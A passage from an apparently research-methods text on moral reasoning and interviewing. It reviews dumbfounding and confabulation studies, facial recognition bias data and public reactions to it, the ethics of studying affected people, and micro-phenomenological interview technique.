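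The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, who could pick reasons from a printed list or add their own. Twenty-one disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer recited the precautions Julie and Mark had taken and declared that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons students cited fell from about two to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, so they appeared dumbfounded. Yet at the end all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences.

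When Royzman and colleagues pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Six could not explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible. Some students had also cited a rule against incest, which the interviewer's speech about harm did not address, and most of them also said they had no reasons.

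An interviewer could easily do the same to the woman. If he asks her to assume that facial recognition is equally accurate for everybody, she will probably stop mentioning errors because he has ruled them out of the conversation, but she may not believe him. His transcript would then show her dropping a reason she still holds.

#### The stricter procedure

In their final study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. They counted a student as having no reason to condemn the siblings only if the student believed both that the act did no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when somebody gets hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions, and just four of them had said that the act was not OK.

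The researchers interviewed these four. One changed her verdict, another gave up the principle that only harm matters, and a third said he had been reporting what society thinks and did not disapprove himself. The fourth acknowledged that his answers conflicted but could not or would not resolve the conflict. This left one dumbfounded person in 53 (1.9%), a rate not significantly different from zero.

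The study is good evidence that the original interview overcounted dumbfounding. It is weaker evidence that dumbfounding hardly exists, because one case among 53 people is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%. The procedure had also ruled out 39 of the 53 before the interviews began. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a university lecture handout, adds that the original prediction was that people would be dumbfounded more often by harmless offences than by harmful ones. Royzman and colleagues did not test this, because they used only the sibling story.

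In the second study, six students began with declarations such as "it's just wrong", and all six appealed to a rule or a code of conduct when the interviewer asked them to elaborate. Haidt had treated such declarations as a sign that people lacked reasons, but these students gave reasons after one more question.

#### Harm that might have happened

Even a student who believed the story could give another reason for condemning Julie and Mark, which is that they took a risk that happened to turn out well. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people condemn them in the same way as a drunk driver who gets home safely but could have killed somebody. Telling people that no harm was done does not answer this objection.

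In their first experiment, 238 Americans read slightly altered versions of two stories, in one of which Julie and Mark were first cousins. People who thought that harm had been more likely also judged the act to be more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the woman who ate human flesh. A second experiment with 205 people added questions about emotion, and disgust turned out to be more closely related to the verdict than risk was:

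| | Disgust and wrongness | Perceived risk and wrongness | Disgust and perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Eating human flesh | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Since disgust, beliefs about risk and condemnation go together, earlier findings that linked disgust to these verdicts might partly reflect beliefs about risk. It is also possible that someone who is disgusted by an act and condemns it then infers that it must be dangerous. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew some people's attention to harms that could have occurred but had not, and found that this made their judgements more severe. This shows that people respond to the reason when somebody points it out, but not that they had been relying on it before.

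### Agreeing with a reason and judging from it

Suppose John suggests a swim and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that the place will be crowded anyway because of a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Exactly!" Pat sincerely agrees, but the crowd played no part in his decision. McHugh, McGann and colleagues use a similar story in *Reasons or rationalizations* to argue against the stricter procedure, which assumes that people who endorse a reason on a questionnaire based their judgment on it. Likewise, the woman might say "exactly" if her friend mentioned that Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant.

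They propose two further requirements, that people should be able to state the reason before anyone suggests it and that they should apply it to other cases. In the largest of their studies, 502 people recruited online rated the siblings' behaviour and typed a reason. After reading counter-arguments, they chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the behaviour, it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted people who chose the second answer as dumbfounded. They also asked whether people believed the act was harmless, whether breaking a norm is always wrong, and whether they objected to other risky activities, such as boxing and rugby.

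| Whom the researchers excluded for having a reason | People left | Dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who had also stated the reason themselves | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As in the row above, but a harm reason counted only if the person also applied it consistently | 345 | 69 (20%) |

Excluding everybody who endorses a reason clearly goes too far. Of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 66 had endorsed a reason for condemning it, so endorsing a reason did not lead them to condemn it.

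The consistency requirement is less convincing. Someone can object to siblings risking their relationship and still accept boxing, because boxers know the dangers and have trained for them. In an earlier study, only one of 111 people stated the harm principle, endorsed it and applied it to every example. Because nearly everyone fails the requirement, it does little to show who judged from a concern about harm. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

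It is better to ask people for their reasons before suggesting any, and this takes an interviewer no extra work. The woman should say in her own words why the arrest was unfair before she sees a list that includes biased software. She could still have made up her reason a moment earlier, though, so even an unprompted reason may not be the one that led to her judgment.

### How common dumbfounding is

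How much people can say about their reasons depends on how researchers test it. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), an interviewer challenged people about four stories. People admitted to having no reason 17% of the time, and another 9% of the time they fell back on a bare declaration such as "it's just wrong". When people did the task on a computer and could select an admission of having no reason, the rate was 20% in a college sample and 16% among paid online participants. Including bare declarations that people typed raised these figures to 32% and 24%. When the computer offered a bare declaration as one of the answers, the rates were high for every story. Haidt and Royzman disagree about whether to count "it's just wrong" as dumbfounding, so none of these figures is neutral.

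#### Judging with something else on one's mind

Giving reasons takes effort. Haidt and Björklund reported that students doing an attention task at the same time were dumbfounded more often, although their verdicts stayed the same. They never published that experiment in full, and later attempts had mixed results. In two of the four studies McHugh (2018) describes, a mental load made people less likely to give reasons. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a much larger pre-registered study of 1,686 people, found that load reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding. According to the lecture notes, it found no clear evidence either way for the sibling story.

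This does not show whether people remember the real reasons for their judgements or invent them, because distraction would make both harder. Either way, interviewers shouldn't conclude that people have no reasons just because they can't give any while busy with something else.

#### Beyond Western participants

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave similar computer tasks to people in China, in India, and in a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They replaced the sibling and cannibalism stories for the mixed group because these might cause offence. The table shows how many people said that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason.

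| | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mixed group (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save one's wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Siblings sleeping together | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| Eating human flesh | 31% | 24% | not asked |
| Breaking a promise to one's dying mother | not asked | not asked | 9% |
| Eating the family's dead dog | not asked | not asked | 16% |
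| Dumbfounded at least once | 50% | 49% | 39% |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the cannibalism story, and 38% of them were dumbfounded. So the response is not limited to Western students, but the figures can't be used to rank cultures, because the researchers recruited participants through universities or among graduates, and the Indian and mixed groups did the task in English.

The bridge story had the highest rate in both of those groups, which is odd, because a man dies in it and anybody who thinks that pushing him is wrong has an obvious reason to give. Perhaps some people thought of this reason, read the counter-arguments, and concluded that they had lost. McHugh and colleagues reply that such people could still look for another reason or change their minds, and that people dislike admitting that they have no reason, so those who admit it probably mean it. That may be true,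 but if an argument can leave people dumbfounded about a killing, then being dumbfounded at the end of it is poor evidence of how they reached their judgement.

### Comparing reasons with known influences

In all of these studies, researchers have to rely largely on what a person says to decide whether that person had a reason, which is partly why the dispute has lasted so long. Researchers learn more by changing one feature of a case, checking whether people's judgements change, and then asking them why.

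Cushman, Young and Hauser found that people judging their pairs of dilemmas could usually account for the influence of action or omission, but mostly not for that of means or side effect. The same person might therefore seem articulate about one distinction and dumbfounded by another. An interviewer who asked only about action and omission, for example by comparing police officers who lied with officers who stayed silent, would probably overestimate how well people understand their own judgements.

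However, people can give the correct reason for a judgment without having noticed it influence them. Nearly everyone has heard that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A volunteer who compared two of her own ratings and noticed that only one of the stories involved an action could have worked out the explanation as an outsider would.

#### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that this is what people usually do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers suggested that it had an effect, almost everybody denied it.

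This shows that people can be wrong about what influenced them. To show that people infer their reasons, Nisbett and Wilson described some experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would have influenced somebody in that situation. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' own explanations. If participants could observe the causes of their behaviour, they should have done better than people who were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what makes people act. Such beliefs are often correct, so an inferred reason may be correct too, but even then it is only a good guess of the kind somebody else could make.

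The stockings are an extreme example, since the shoppers had to choose between identical pairs and so had no good reason to prefer one. The experiment also shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced. Some of those who picked the pair on the far right would presumably have picked it wherever it lay, and they were right to deny that its position mattered.

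Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and usually know their own emotions and plans better than an observer does. They doubted that people know the process that leads from these to a judgement.

### Defending an opinion one never gave

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported an experiment that raises similar doubts about moral opinions. They gave 160 volunteers a paper survey with 12 moral statements and asked how far they agreed with each. Some rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

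The researchers then asked people to explain some of their answers. By this time, they had used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of the statements, while the ratings stayed the same. Somebody who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Sixty-nine percent of people accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and 53% clearly argued at least once for the opposite of what they had originally said.

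Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the judgement. Confabulation is easier to be sure of here than in the dumbfounding experiments, because when a man who opposed surveillance a moment ago explains that it keeps people safe, his explanation cannot be why he opposed it.

He may still have had a reason for his original opinion. Many people can see arguments on both sides of surveillance, and a man who finds his own mark next to a statement may trust the paper over his memory. Nearly a third of the volunteers also caught both reversals. So the experiment shows that a fluent and sincere explanation can be invented, but not that people generally invent their reasons.

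### What guided interviewing can recover

Johansson, Hall and other colleagues had earlier used a similar trick with photographs. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had chosen it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in a 2013 paper, report that 79.6% of the original swaps went undetected.

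Petitmengin's team suspected that people miss the swap because nobody has helped them recall how they chose. For some choices, an expert interviewer therefore guided the participant in describing the choice in detail. This was an early use of what became the micro-phenomenological interview, which takes a person back through one brief past experience to describe how it unfolded. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. The team concluded that Nisbett and Wilson were right that people usually notice little about their own decisions, but wrong if they thought this could not change.

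This large improvement suggests that one failed answer to a "why" question is weak evidence of what a person could report with help. But people were choosing between faces, not making moral judgements. The interview also made them think longer about their choice, which could help anybody recognise the wrong photo, whatever the interviewer's technique.

People can detect that a photo they chose has been swapped if they remember the choice, even if they don't know what caused it. A woman may remember correctly that she noticed the earrings first, then felt drawn to the face, then decided. She would reject a photo of somebody without earrings, but she might still have chosen the same face if its owner had worn none.

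A good description can be useful to a researcher even when the person giving it misunderstands its significance. With careful guidance, one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might have described moving along the row from left to right, putting off a decision, and feeling satisfied with the last pair. She might still have insisted that position had not affected her choice. The researcher could accept her account of the sequence and suspect from it that position had influenced her.

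### Which reports to trust and which to test

Researchers can therefore be fairly confident in people's reports of what they felt and noticed, and in what order, if the reports concern one particular occasion and nobody is arguing with or distracting the person reporting. They should treat reports of what caused a judgement as hypotheses. The two kinds of report differ in reliability only by degree, since people also forget feelings or remember events in a neater order than they happened.

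The woman might say that her jaw tightened when she heard that the police had not told the court about the search for Dillon's car, which is useful evidence about when her reaction began. If she says that the arrest was unfair because the police hid evidence, the researcher should test that claim by changing the fact. The researcher can start by asking her to imagine that the police told the court everything, but she has already heard the true story and may want to seem consistent. It is safer to give different versions to two similar groups, although the result will describe the groups rather than her.

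Even this test can mislead when people have more than one reason that would be enough on its own. If the hidden evidence and the unreliable match would each make the arrest seem unfair, removing only one will leave the verdict unchanged, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The researcher also needs to test a version without either.

A reason that fails the test is still worth recording. The woman may discover that hidden evidence had little effect on her first reaction and decide, on reflection, that it is the most serious thing the police did. A designer may want to know this because it shows what she is prepared to defend. Many people in Hall's experiment defended the opposite of their own answers within minutes, so it would be wise to ask her again on another day, without showing her her first answer.

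## Choosing cases and participants: reactions to biased facial recognition

To find out whether unequal error rates, hidden evidence or something else makes an arrest seem unfair, a researcher needs stories that differ only in the feature being tested. Writing them takes some knowledge of how facial recognition goes wrong, because participants given an inaccurate account will react to a system that isn't in use.

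### What the bias is

Some programs guess a trait, such as gender or age, from a face, while others identify a person by comparing a photo with stored ones. The best-known figures on bias come from programs that guess traits. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. The programs mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and they are not evidence about false matches, because the programs did not identify anybody.

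In May 2026 the British government gave the company Cognitec a contract to estimate migrants' ages from their faces. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* describes a US government test in which Cognitec's programs classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18. Cognitec replied that every program in the test showed differences between groups.

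Cognitec also makes the software British police use to search about 19 million custody photos. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of an official test of this software. The testers used photos of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 police photos, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. When a volunteer was not in the database, the correct result was an empty list. The table shows how often the software listed somebody anyway.

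| Person in the search photo | Searches that returned a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Searches for Black women went wrong about 25 times as often as searches for Black men, so "biased against Black people" is a poor summary. The error rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

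A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every result, so these percentages are not chances of arrest. The risk falls on somebody in the database who looks like the person in the search photo, as Robert Dillon did, rather than on the person in the photo.

The rates also depend on how similar two faces must be before the software lists a candidate. The table gives results for a threshold of 0.8. At 0.9 there were no false candidates, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in the database (13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people). The amount of bias is therefore partly a choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office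 has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Cognitec says its own later versions are much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant group differences in one live system, made by Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* covers this test and a separate trial by Cambridge researchers. In the Cambridge trial, four of the six false identifications were of Black participants, who made up about 24% of observations (ZDNet Korea, 2026, in Korean). Six errors are too few for a firm conclusion, especially if several involved the same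 person. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that group differences persist in US government tests of software that checks whether two photos show the same person.

The Cambridge trial also found that the system correctly recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than white people, by 14 percentage points, so a wanted white person was more likely to pass the camera unrecognised. People may well feel differently about this inequality than about false matches, and a researcher who asks only about "bias" will not know which they have in mind.

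No test of this kind can show that bias caused a particular arrest. Dillon was arrested after a false match, but a system that erred equally often with every group would still produce some false matches. The woman who heard about him said that facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, which is true of some systems but may not have contributed to his arrest. A researcher who wants reactions to group bias should state in the story that the system is biased, instead of leaving participants to assume it.

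### Stories, news and demonstrations

A written story gives the researcher the most control. Half of the participants can read that the police told the judge about the contrary evidence, while everything else stays the same. However, a few words in a short text can strongly affect how people react. POST, a research office of the UK Parliament, reports that only ten of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were false. This figure and the 9.9% for Black women in the Cognitec test are both correct, though they describe different systems. A story with only the Metropolitan Police figure would reassure people, while one with only the Cognitec figure would alarm them.

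News reports are more vivid and concern real people, but a researcher can't vary their facts separately. Dillon's story includes a false match, a doubtful line-up, an incomplete warrant application and the lack of an apology, and removing any one of them would mean making up news. The reporter or publisher may also favor one side, as the ACLU does.

#### A deliberately flawed display

A live demonstration can make the participant the subject of the case. For *Biometric Mirror*, Wouters, Kelly and colleagues (2019) set up a large screen next to a library at the University of Melbourne for 50 days. It photographed passers-by who raised a hand to consent, then displayed guesses about their age, gender, race and traits such as attractiveness, aggressiveness and "weirdness".

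The researchers deliberately made the system flawed. They trained it on photos that strangers had rated for these traits. In the photo collection, 83% of the faces were white, and most of the system's guesses were close to random. At the end, it asked visitors to imagine a consequence. When it had rated somebody as aggressive, for example, it asked how they would feel if the police received the data and monitored their movements.

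The screen recorded 798 sessions, and the researchers interviewed 40 visitors for about six minutes each. Most visitors treated the screen as a game. They laughed, took pictures of their results and compared them with friends. When the interviewers asked where else such technology might be used, people mostly thought of policing, and they were largely comfortable with that. They became concerned about profiling after hearing that shops and recruiters use the technology too.

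The personal results made some visitors think harder. One said they would be worried if "an immigration officer thinks I'm aggressive". A man who scored low for responsibility didn't believe the result, because he had cared for his disabled brother. But another visitor thought the results must be right because a computer had produced them, and so had no obvious reason to be outraged. Recruitment companies also got in touch about working together, and at least one was interested in adding the nearly random program to its hiring process.

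The playful mood limits what researchers can conclude from the visitors' comments. Several visitors said they felt safe because a university was running the study, and the display had no power over them. The display also guessed traits rather than identifying people, so the comments are better evidence of how people react to machines that infer character than of how they react to false matches.

#### What people have lived through

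Other researchers ask people about technology that already affects their lives. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom designed technology, about software that guesses gender. The participants were overwhelmingly negative about it. They worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered, and they doubted that software could recognise something so subjective at all. That doubt would remain even if error rates were equal across groups, which would resolve a complaint based on *Gender Shades*.

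Biometric Mirror also labelled everybody male or female. Wouters and colleagues expected visitors to comment on this, but nobody did. They suspect that a display resembling real surveillance put off the people who most often suffer from profiling. The two studies show how much the choice of participants can matter, since a researcher with only the Melbourne interviews could have concluded that people do not mind automatic gender labels.

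Unlike an invented story, a real experience also gives an interviewer a particular moment to ask about. But the interviewer can't change one fact in it to see what difference that makes, as they can with a story. It therefore makes sense to use both, starting with the real experience so that the stories don't suggest reasons to the participant.

### The same outcome with a different cause

People may react differently to the same injustice depending on whether a person or a machine is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies with 3,978 people, of whom 3,569 remained after those who failed attention checks were excluded. In the typical story, a technology company hires almost no women. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women's applications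 lower ratings, and others read that a self-learning algorithm had done so.

The last column of the table gives the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
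| Outrage, Norwegian technology workers (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| Outrage, story set at Amazon (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination, men only (0–100) | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

Five more studies, which covered race and age as well as gender, found differences in outrage ranging from 0.26 to 0.80. The lowest figure came from the largest sample, so it is probably the most reliable estimate. People were still fairly outraged at the algorithm, but less so.

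In two of the main studies, the researchers found a significant difference in outrage only after adding more participants to the first batch. They registered the extra recruitment in advance, and the results remained significant after a statistical correction, but needing more participants is another reason not to expect a large effect.

#### Perceived motive

Bigman and colleagues think that people are less outraged because they see less prejudice behind an algorithm's decisions. In the second study in the table, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers took perceived motive into account. This alone does not show that perceived motive caused the difference, since people who were already angry may have been more likely to see prejudice.

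A better test varied who had written the algorithm. Some participants read that it came from a company run by men and known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a company run by women with equal pay. Outrage averaged 5.83 for the first company and 4.96 for the second, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. The first figure was nearly the same as for a human discriminator, so a detail about the programmers made more difference than whether a machine or a person had rated the applicants. The researchers acknowledge, though, that some of the anger may have been at the company's treatment of its own staff.

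Another result fits the explanation less well. When the researchers described the algorithm as thinking like a human, participants saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged. Ignorance about computers does not seem to explain the difference either, because among the Norwegian workers it was largest for those who said they knew the most about AI.

It also matters whom the question is about. In one study, researchers asked about outrage at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Before, outrage averaged 24 out of 100 if the company screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 if it used a person. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, not significantly different. Outrage rose less with the algorithm, but the company was no better off because participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start.

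Bigman and colleagues studied hiring and only suspect that the pattern holds elsewhere, but it agrees with the early ultimatum-game experiment in which students' skin responded to unfair offers from people but not from computers. A wrongful arrest is more complicated because it involves both software and police. "The software picked out the wrong man" and "the police arrested a man because he looked like a suspect" can describe the same event, but they suggest different culprits. Mentioning the lobbying that Wilding and Boffey describe would add a motive, although that motive is a desire for more suspects, not a dislike of any group. Including it in some versions of a story but not others would be a mistake unless the researcher wants to study motive.

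### Intellectual, moral and political outrage

*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) suggests that arguments about biased AI become heated because machines are taking the place of moral agents. It divides the resulting outrage into three kinds. Intellectual outrage comes from confusion about what counts as a person. Calling a program biased implies that it can weigh alternatives and choose between them, and some people feel a need to correct this. Moral outrage is a response to dehumanisation, when something without a conscience decides what a person deserves and its operators can avoid feeling guilty. Political outrage is a response to a loss of power. For example, a loan applicant has nobody to appeal to if a computer refuses the loan and the loan officer cannot overrule it.

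They offer this as a conjecture and have no data from participants, so it is worth testing against what people have said.

| Complaint | Closest kind |
|---|---|
| A computer leaves no room for subtleties (Melbourne visitor who worked in welfare) | Moral |
| People with wrong results would be "at the mercy of AI" (Melbourne visitor) | Political |
| Software cannot recognise something as subjective as gender (transgender interviewees) | Intellectual or moral |
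| Unreliable judgements from faces would encourage prejudice (Melbourne visitor) | None |
| Facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups (the woman who heard about Dillon) | None |
| Nobody told the regulator about the bias | Political, in part |

The last complaint comes from the data protection regulator. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner calls it disappointing that her office had not previously heard about the bias in the police software, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Her complaint is about a loss of oversight, and the blame for it falls on the people who failed to pass on the information rather than on the machine.

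The division works quite well for worries about machines replacing people. Its main weakness is that it doesn't obviously cover the complaint that one group suffers more errors than another. Bridewell and colleagues think that arguments about bias mask deeper concerns about personhood. That may be true of some quarrels between computer scientists, but the woman's complaint makes sense without any appeal to personhood.

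The hiring studies give some evidence that people aren't mainly outraged that a machine has taken a person's place, since discrimination by an algorithm outraged participants less than discrimination by a human. But before they knew of any discrimination, participants objected more to the company that used an algorithm, as Bridewell and colleagues would expect. So people probably react both to the use of the machine and to the unfair result. A researcher can separate the two reactions with a version of the story in which a detective compares the photos by eye and makes the same mistakes.

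The three kinds are a reasonable start for sorting interview answers, but the researcher should add unequal treatment, privacy, and the conduct of the people in charge. Two people should sort the answers independently because some answers, like the transgender interviewees' doubts, fit more than one kind.

### Whom to ask and how many

A person's direct risk from a biased face search depends on whether their photo is in the database, as well as on the error rate for their group. British police compare search photos with custody photos, so a Black woman whom they have never detained can't turn up as a false match in those searches. She may still worry about her sister, or about live cameras. A researcher looking for people at direct risk would have to recruit people with custody photos, whom online panels don't usually identify.

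Some people affected by biased facial recognition do not know it. According to *Police use of inaccurate facial recognition risks misidentification and wrongful arrests*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch's response to a police inspectorate report, officers do not log their face searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. Those who do know, often because they have sued or spoken to a journalist, are probably not typical of the people affected.

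Affected people can describe consequences that nobody else would think of. Unaffected people are easier to recruit in large numbers, and their reactions show how the wider public would judge a case, but they may be more forgiving of software. One of the additional studies by Bigman and colleagues recruited 1,503 people to resemble the UK population. Men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. Women showed a smaller difference that was only borderline statistically significant. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as a lead to follow up. The comparison is between bias against one's own group and bias against another group. None of the women had applied for the job, so it doesn't show how people react to bias against themselves.

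For an experiment with two versions of a story, a common rule of thumb is:

people per version ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the expected difference in standard deviations, and the result is the number of people needed per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference of 0.42 requires about 90 people per version, and a difference of 0.2 requires 400, or 800 in total. Bigman and colleagues aimed for 800 when their first sample was inconclusive.

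Comparing affected with unaffected people takes many more participants. Suppose switching from a human to an algorithm lowers outrage by 0.4 standard deviations among unaffected people and 0.2 among affected people. Detecting that difference requires about 800 people for each combination of group and story, or 3,200 in total. Half of them must have been through a false match, and few researchers could find 1,600 such people. Researchers will usually have to describe what affected people say without measuring precisely how they differ from others.

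Interviews require fewer people because they are meant to discover reasons, not count them. If one person in ten would give a certain reason, the chance of hearing it at least once is about 75% with 13 interviews, 96% with 30 and 99% with 40. These figures assume a random sample, which neither the Melbourne nor the gender-recognition interviews had. A reason that is common among affected people but rare in general could be missing from even a large public sample, so setting a separate target for each group is better.

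### Avoiding a second injury

Demonstrating biased software to participants can repeat the harm it is meant to illustrate. Showing a transgender participant a wrong gender label, or telling a man who was falsely arrested that a computer has matched him again, would hurt for the same reason as the original mistake. Researchers can usually learn what they need with less risk by using a written story about somebody else.

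Wouters and colleagues took considerable care over Biometric Mirror. Visitors had to consent more than once, and could end the session by covering their eyes or walking away. The researchers put contact details for a counselling service beside the screen, explained the study on a web page, and told people how to have their data removed. They first tested the display on research staff. Two colleagues raised ethical concerns, which the team attributed to a lack of public information about the study's purpose.

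Even so, a bystander once ended another visitor's session by putting a hand in front of her face. The researchers realised that a bystander could also have consented on a visitor's behalf by raising a hand. They were not always present, so they could not check on everyone afterwards. They admit they may have underestimated the risk to vulnerable people. Nobody complained, but a person who felt humiliated in front of friends might have left without saying anything.

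Private interviews avoid the audience but still have risks. The participant should decide which parts of the experience to talk about, and the interviewer should offer to pause or stop before the participant has to ask. Arguing against each reason the participant gives, as in the moral dumbfounding studies, would be a bad way to treat someone the police have already disbelieved. The interviewer should check in a few days later, since distress can come after the interview. Anyone suing the police, as Dillon is, needs to know before starting whether a court could demand the recording.

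Official testers measure false matches without putting anybody at risk of arrest. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's test, who had all consented, came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. They can help establish how often the software goes wrong, but not what it is like to be arrested because of it. To learn about the experience of arrest, a researcher can often start with accounts that people have already chosen to publish, and ask those people only about what is missing. A legal complaint, for example, focuses on wrongs that a court can put right, and may leave out whatever upset the person most.

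## Interviewing people about what they felt

If a friend asks a woman why an arrest was unfair, her explanation may not describe her first reaction to hearing about it. A researcher interested in that first reaction has to ask about it differently. One carefully developed technique is the micro-phenomenological interview, which helped people notice swapped photos in Petitmengin's experiment. The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch devised the original version for education and for studying how people do their jobs. Petitmengin adapted it for cognitive science and added a procedure for analysing the transcripts.

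In ordinary interviews, people tend to offer opinions, beliefs and general knowledge instead of describing what they did and sensed. In *What's in a BIP?*, Rivière, Malo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how little of our daily experience we attend to. A person can open a door without noticing how she does it. Similarly, she may recall very little about a moral intuition unless somebody helps her look for what came just before it.

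### One moment, step by step

*The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* (Heimann, Boelsbjerg and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the procedure on one of its own authors, Hanne Bess Boelsbjerg. Katrin Heimann asks her to think of one interview that went well and one that was difficult, then interviews her about how she searched her memory for them. *Articulating Experience* (Prpa, Fdili-Alaoui and colleagues, 2020) lists the procedure's steps and reports what five experienced design researchers said about using it.

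The interviewer begins with an agreement. She explains the topic, tells the person that he may refuse a question or stop, and keeps asking for consent with phrases such as "if you agree". The reason is partly ethical, since people may describe things they have never told anyone, but the agreement also seems to affect the results. Ann Light, one of the experts in the study by Prpa and colleagues, had heard researchers complain that the technique did not work, and noticed that they had skipped the agreement. The interviewer should not say what she hopes to find, because someone who knows she is interested in racial bias will look for it.

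The interviewer then helps the participant choose a single moment with a clear beginning and end, ideally a few seconds long. If he talks about facial recognition in general, he can only give an opinion, but he can describe what happened yesterday when the screen lit up. The moment has to be short because describing it takes so long. Heimann spent three and a half hours asking Boelsbjerg about the roughly 40 seconds she had spent searching her memory.

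The moment can come from the person's life, or the researcher can produce it just before the interview, for example by playing a news report about an arrest and then asking about the seconds in which the arrest began to seem unfair. A fresh experience is easier to recall. Bruna Petreca, another of the experts, asked textile designers to remember choosing a fabric, but they talked about choosing fabrics in general, perhaps because many similar occasions had merged in their memories. She did better when she gave them six or seven samples and a design brief and interviewed them as soon as they had chosen. But people may try to please whoever sets them a task. When Light told people what to do on a website, some said afterwards that they had wondered "does she want me to do this".

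To help the person recall the moment, the interviewer asks where he was, how he was standing, and what he could see and hear. Heimann and colleagues compare this to finding lost car keys by thinking back to when you last had them. One remembered detail tends to prompt another, and sensory details also give the person something to describe besides his opinion. When this works, people often look away from the interviewer, slow down, gesture and speak in the present tense.

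From then on she asks "what happened then?" and "how did you notice that?", and avoids "why". If she asks why the event seemed unfair, he has to work out what caused his judgement, which people do badly, and he may start defending it. He is more likely to describe a face on the screen or a lurch in his stomach if she asks how he knew that something was wrong.

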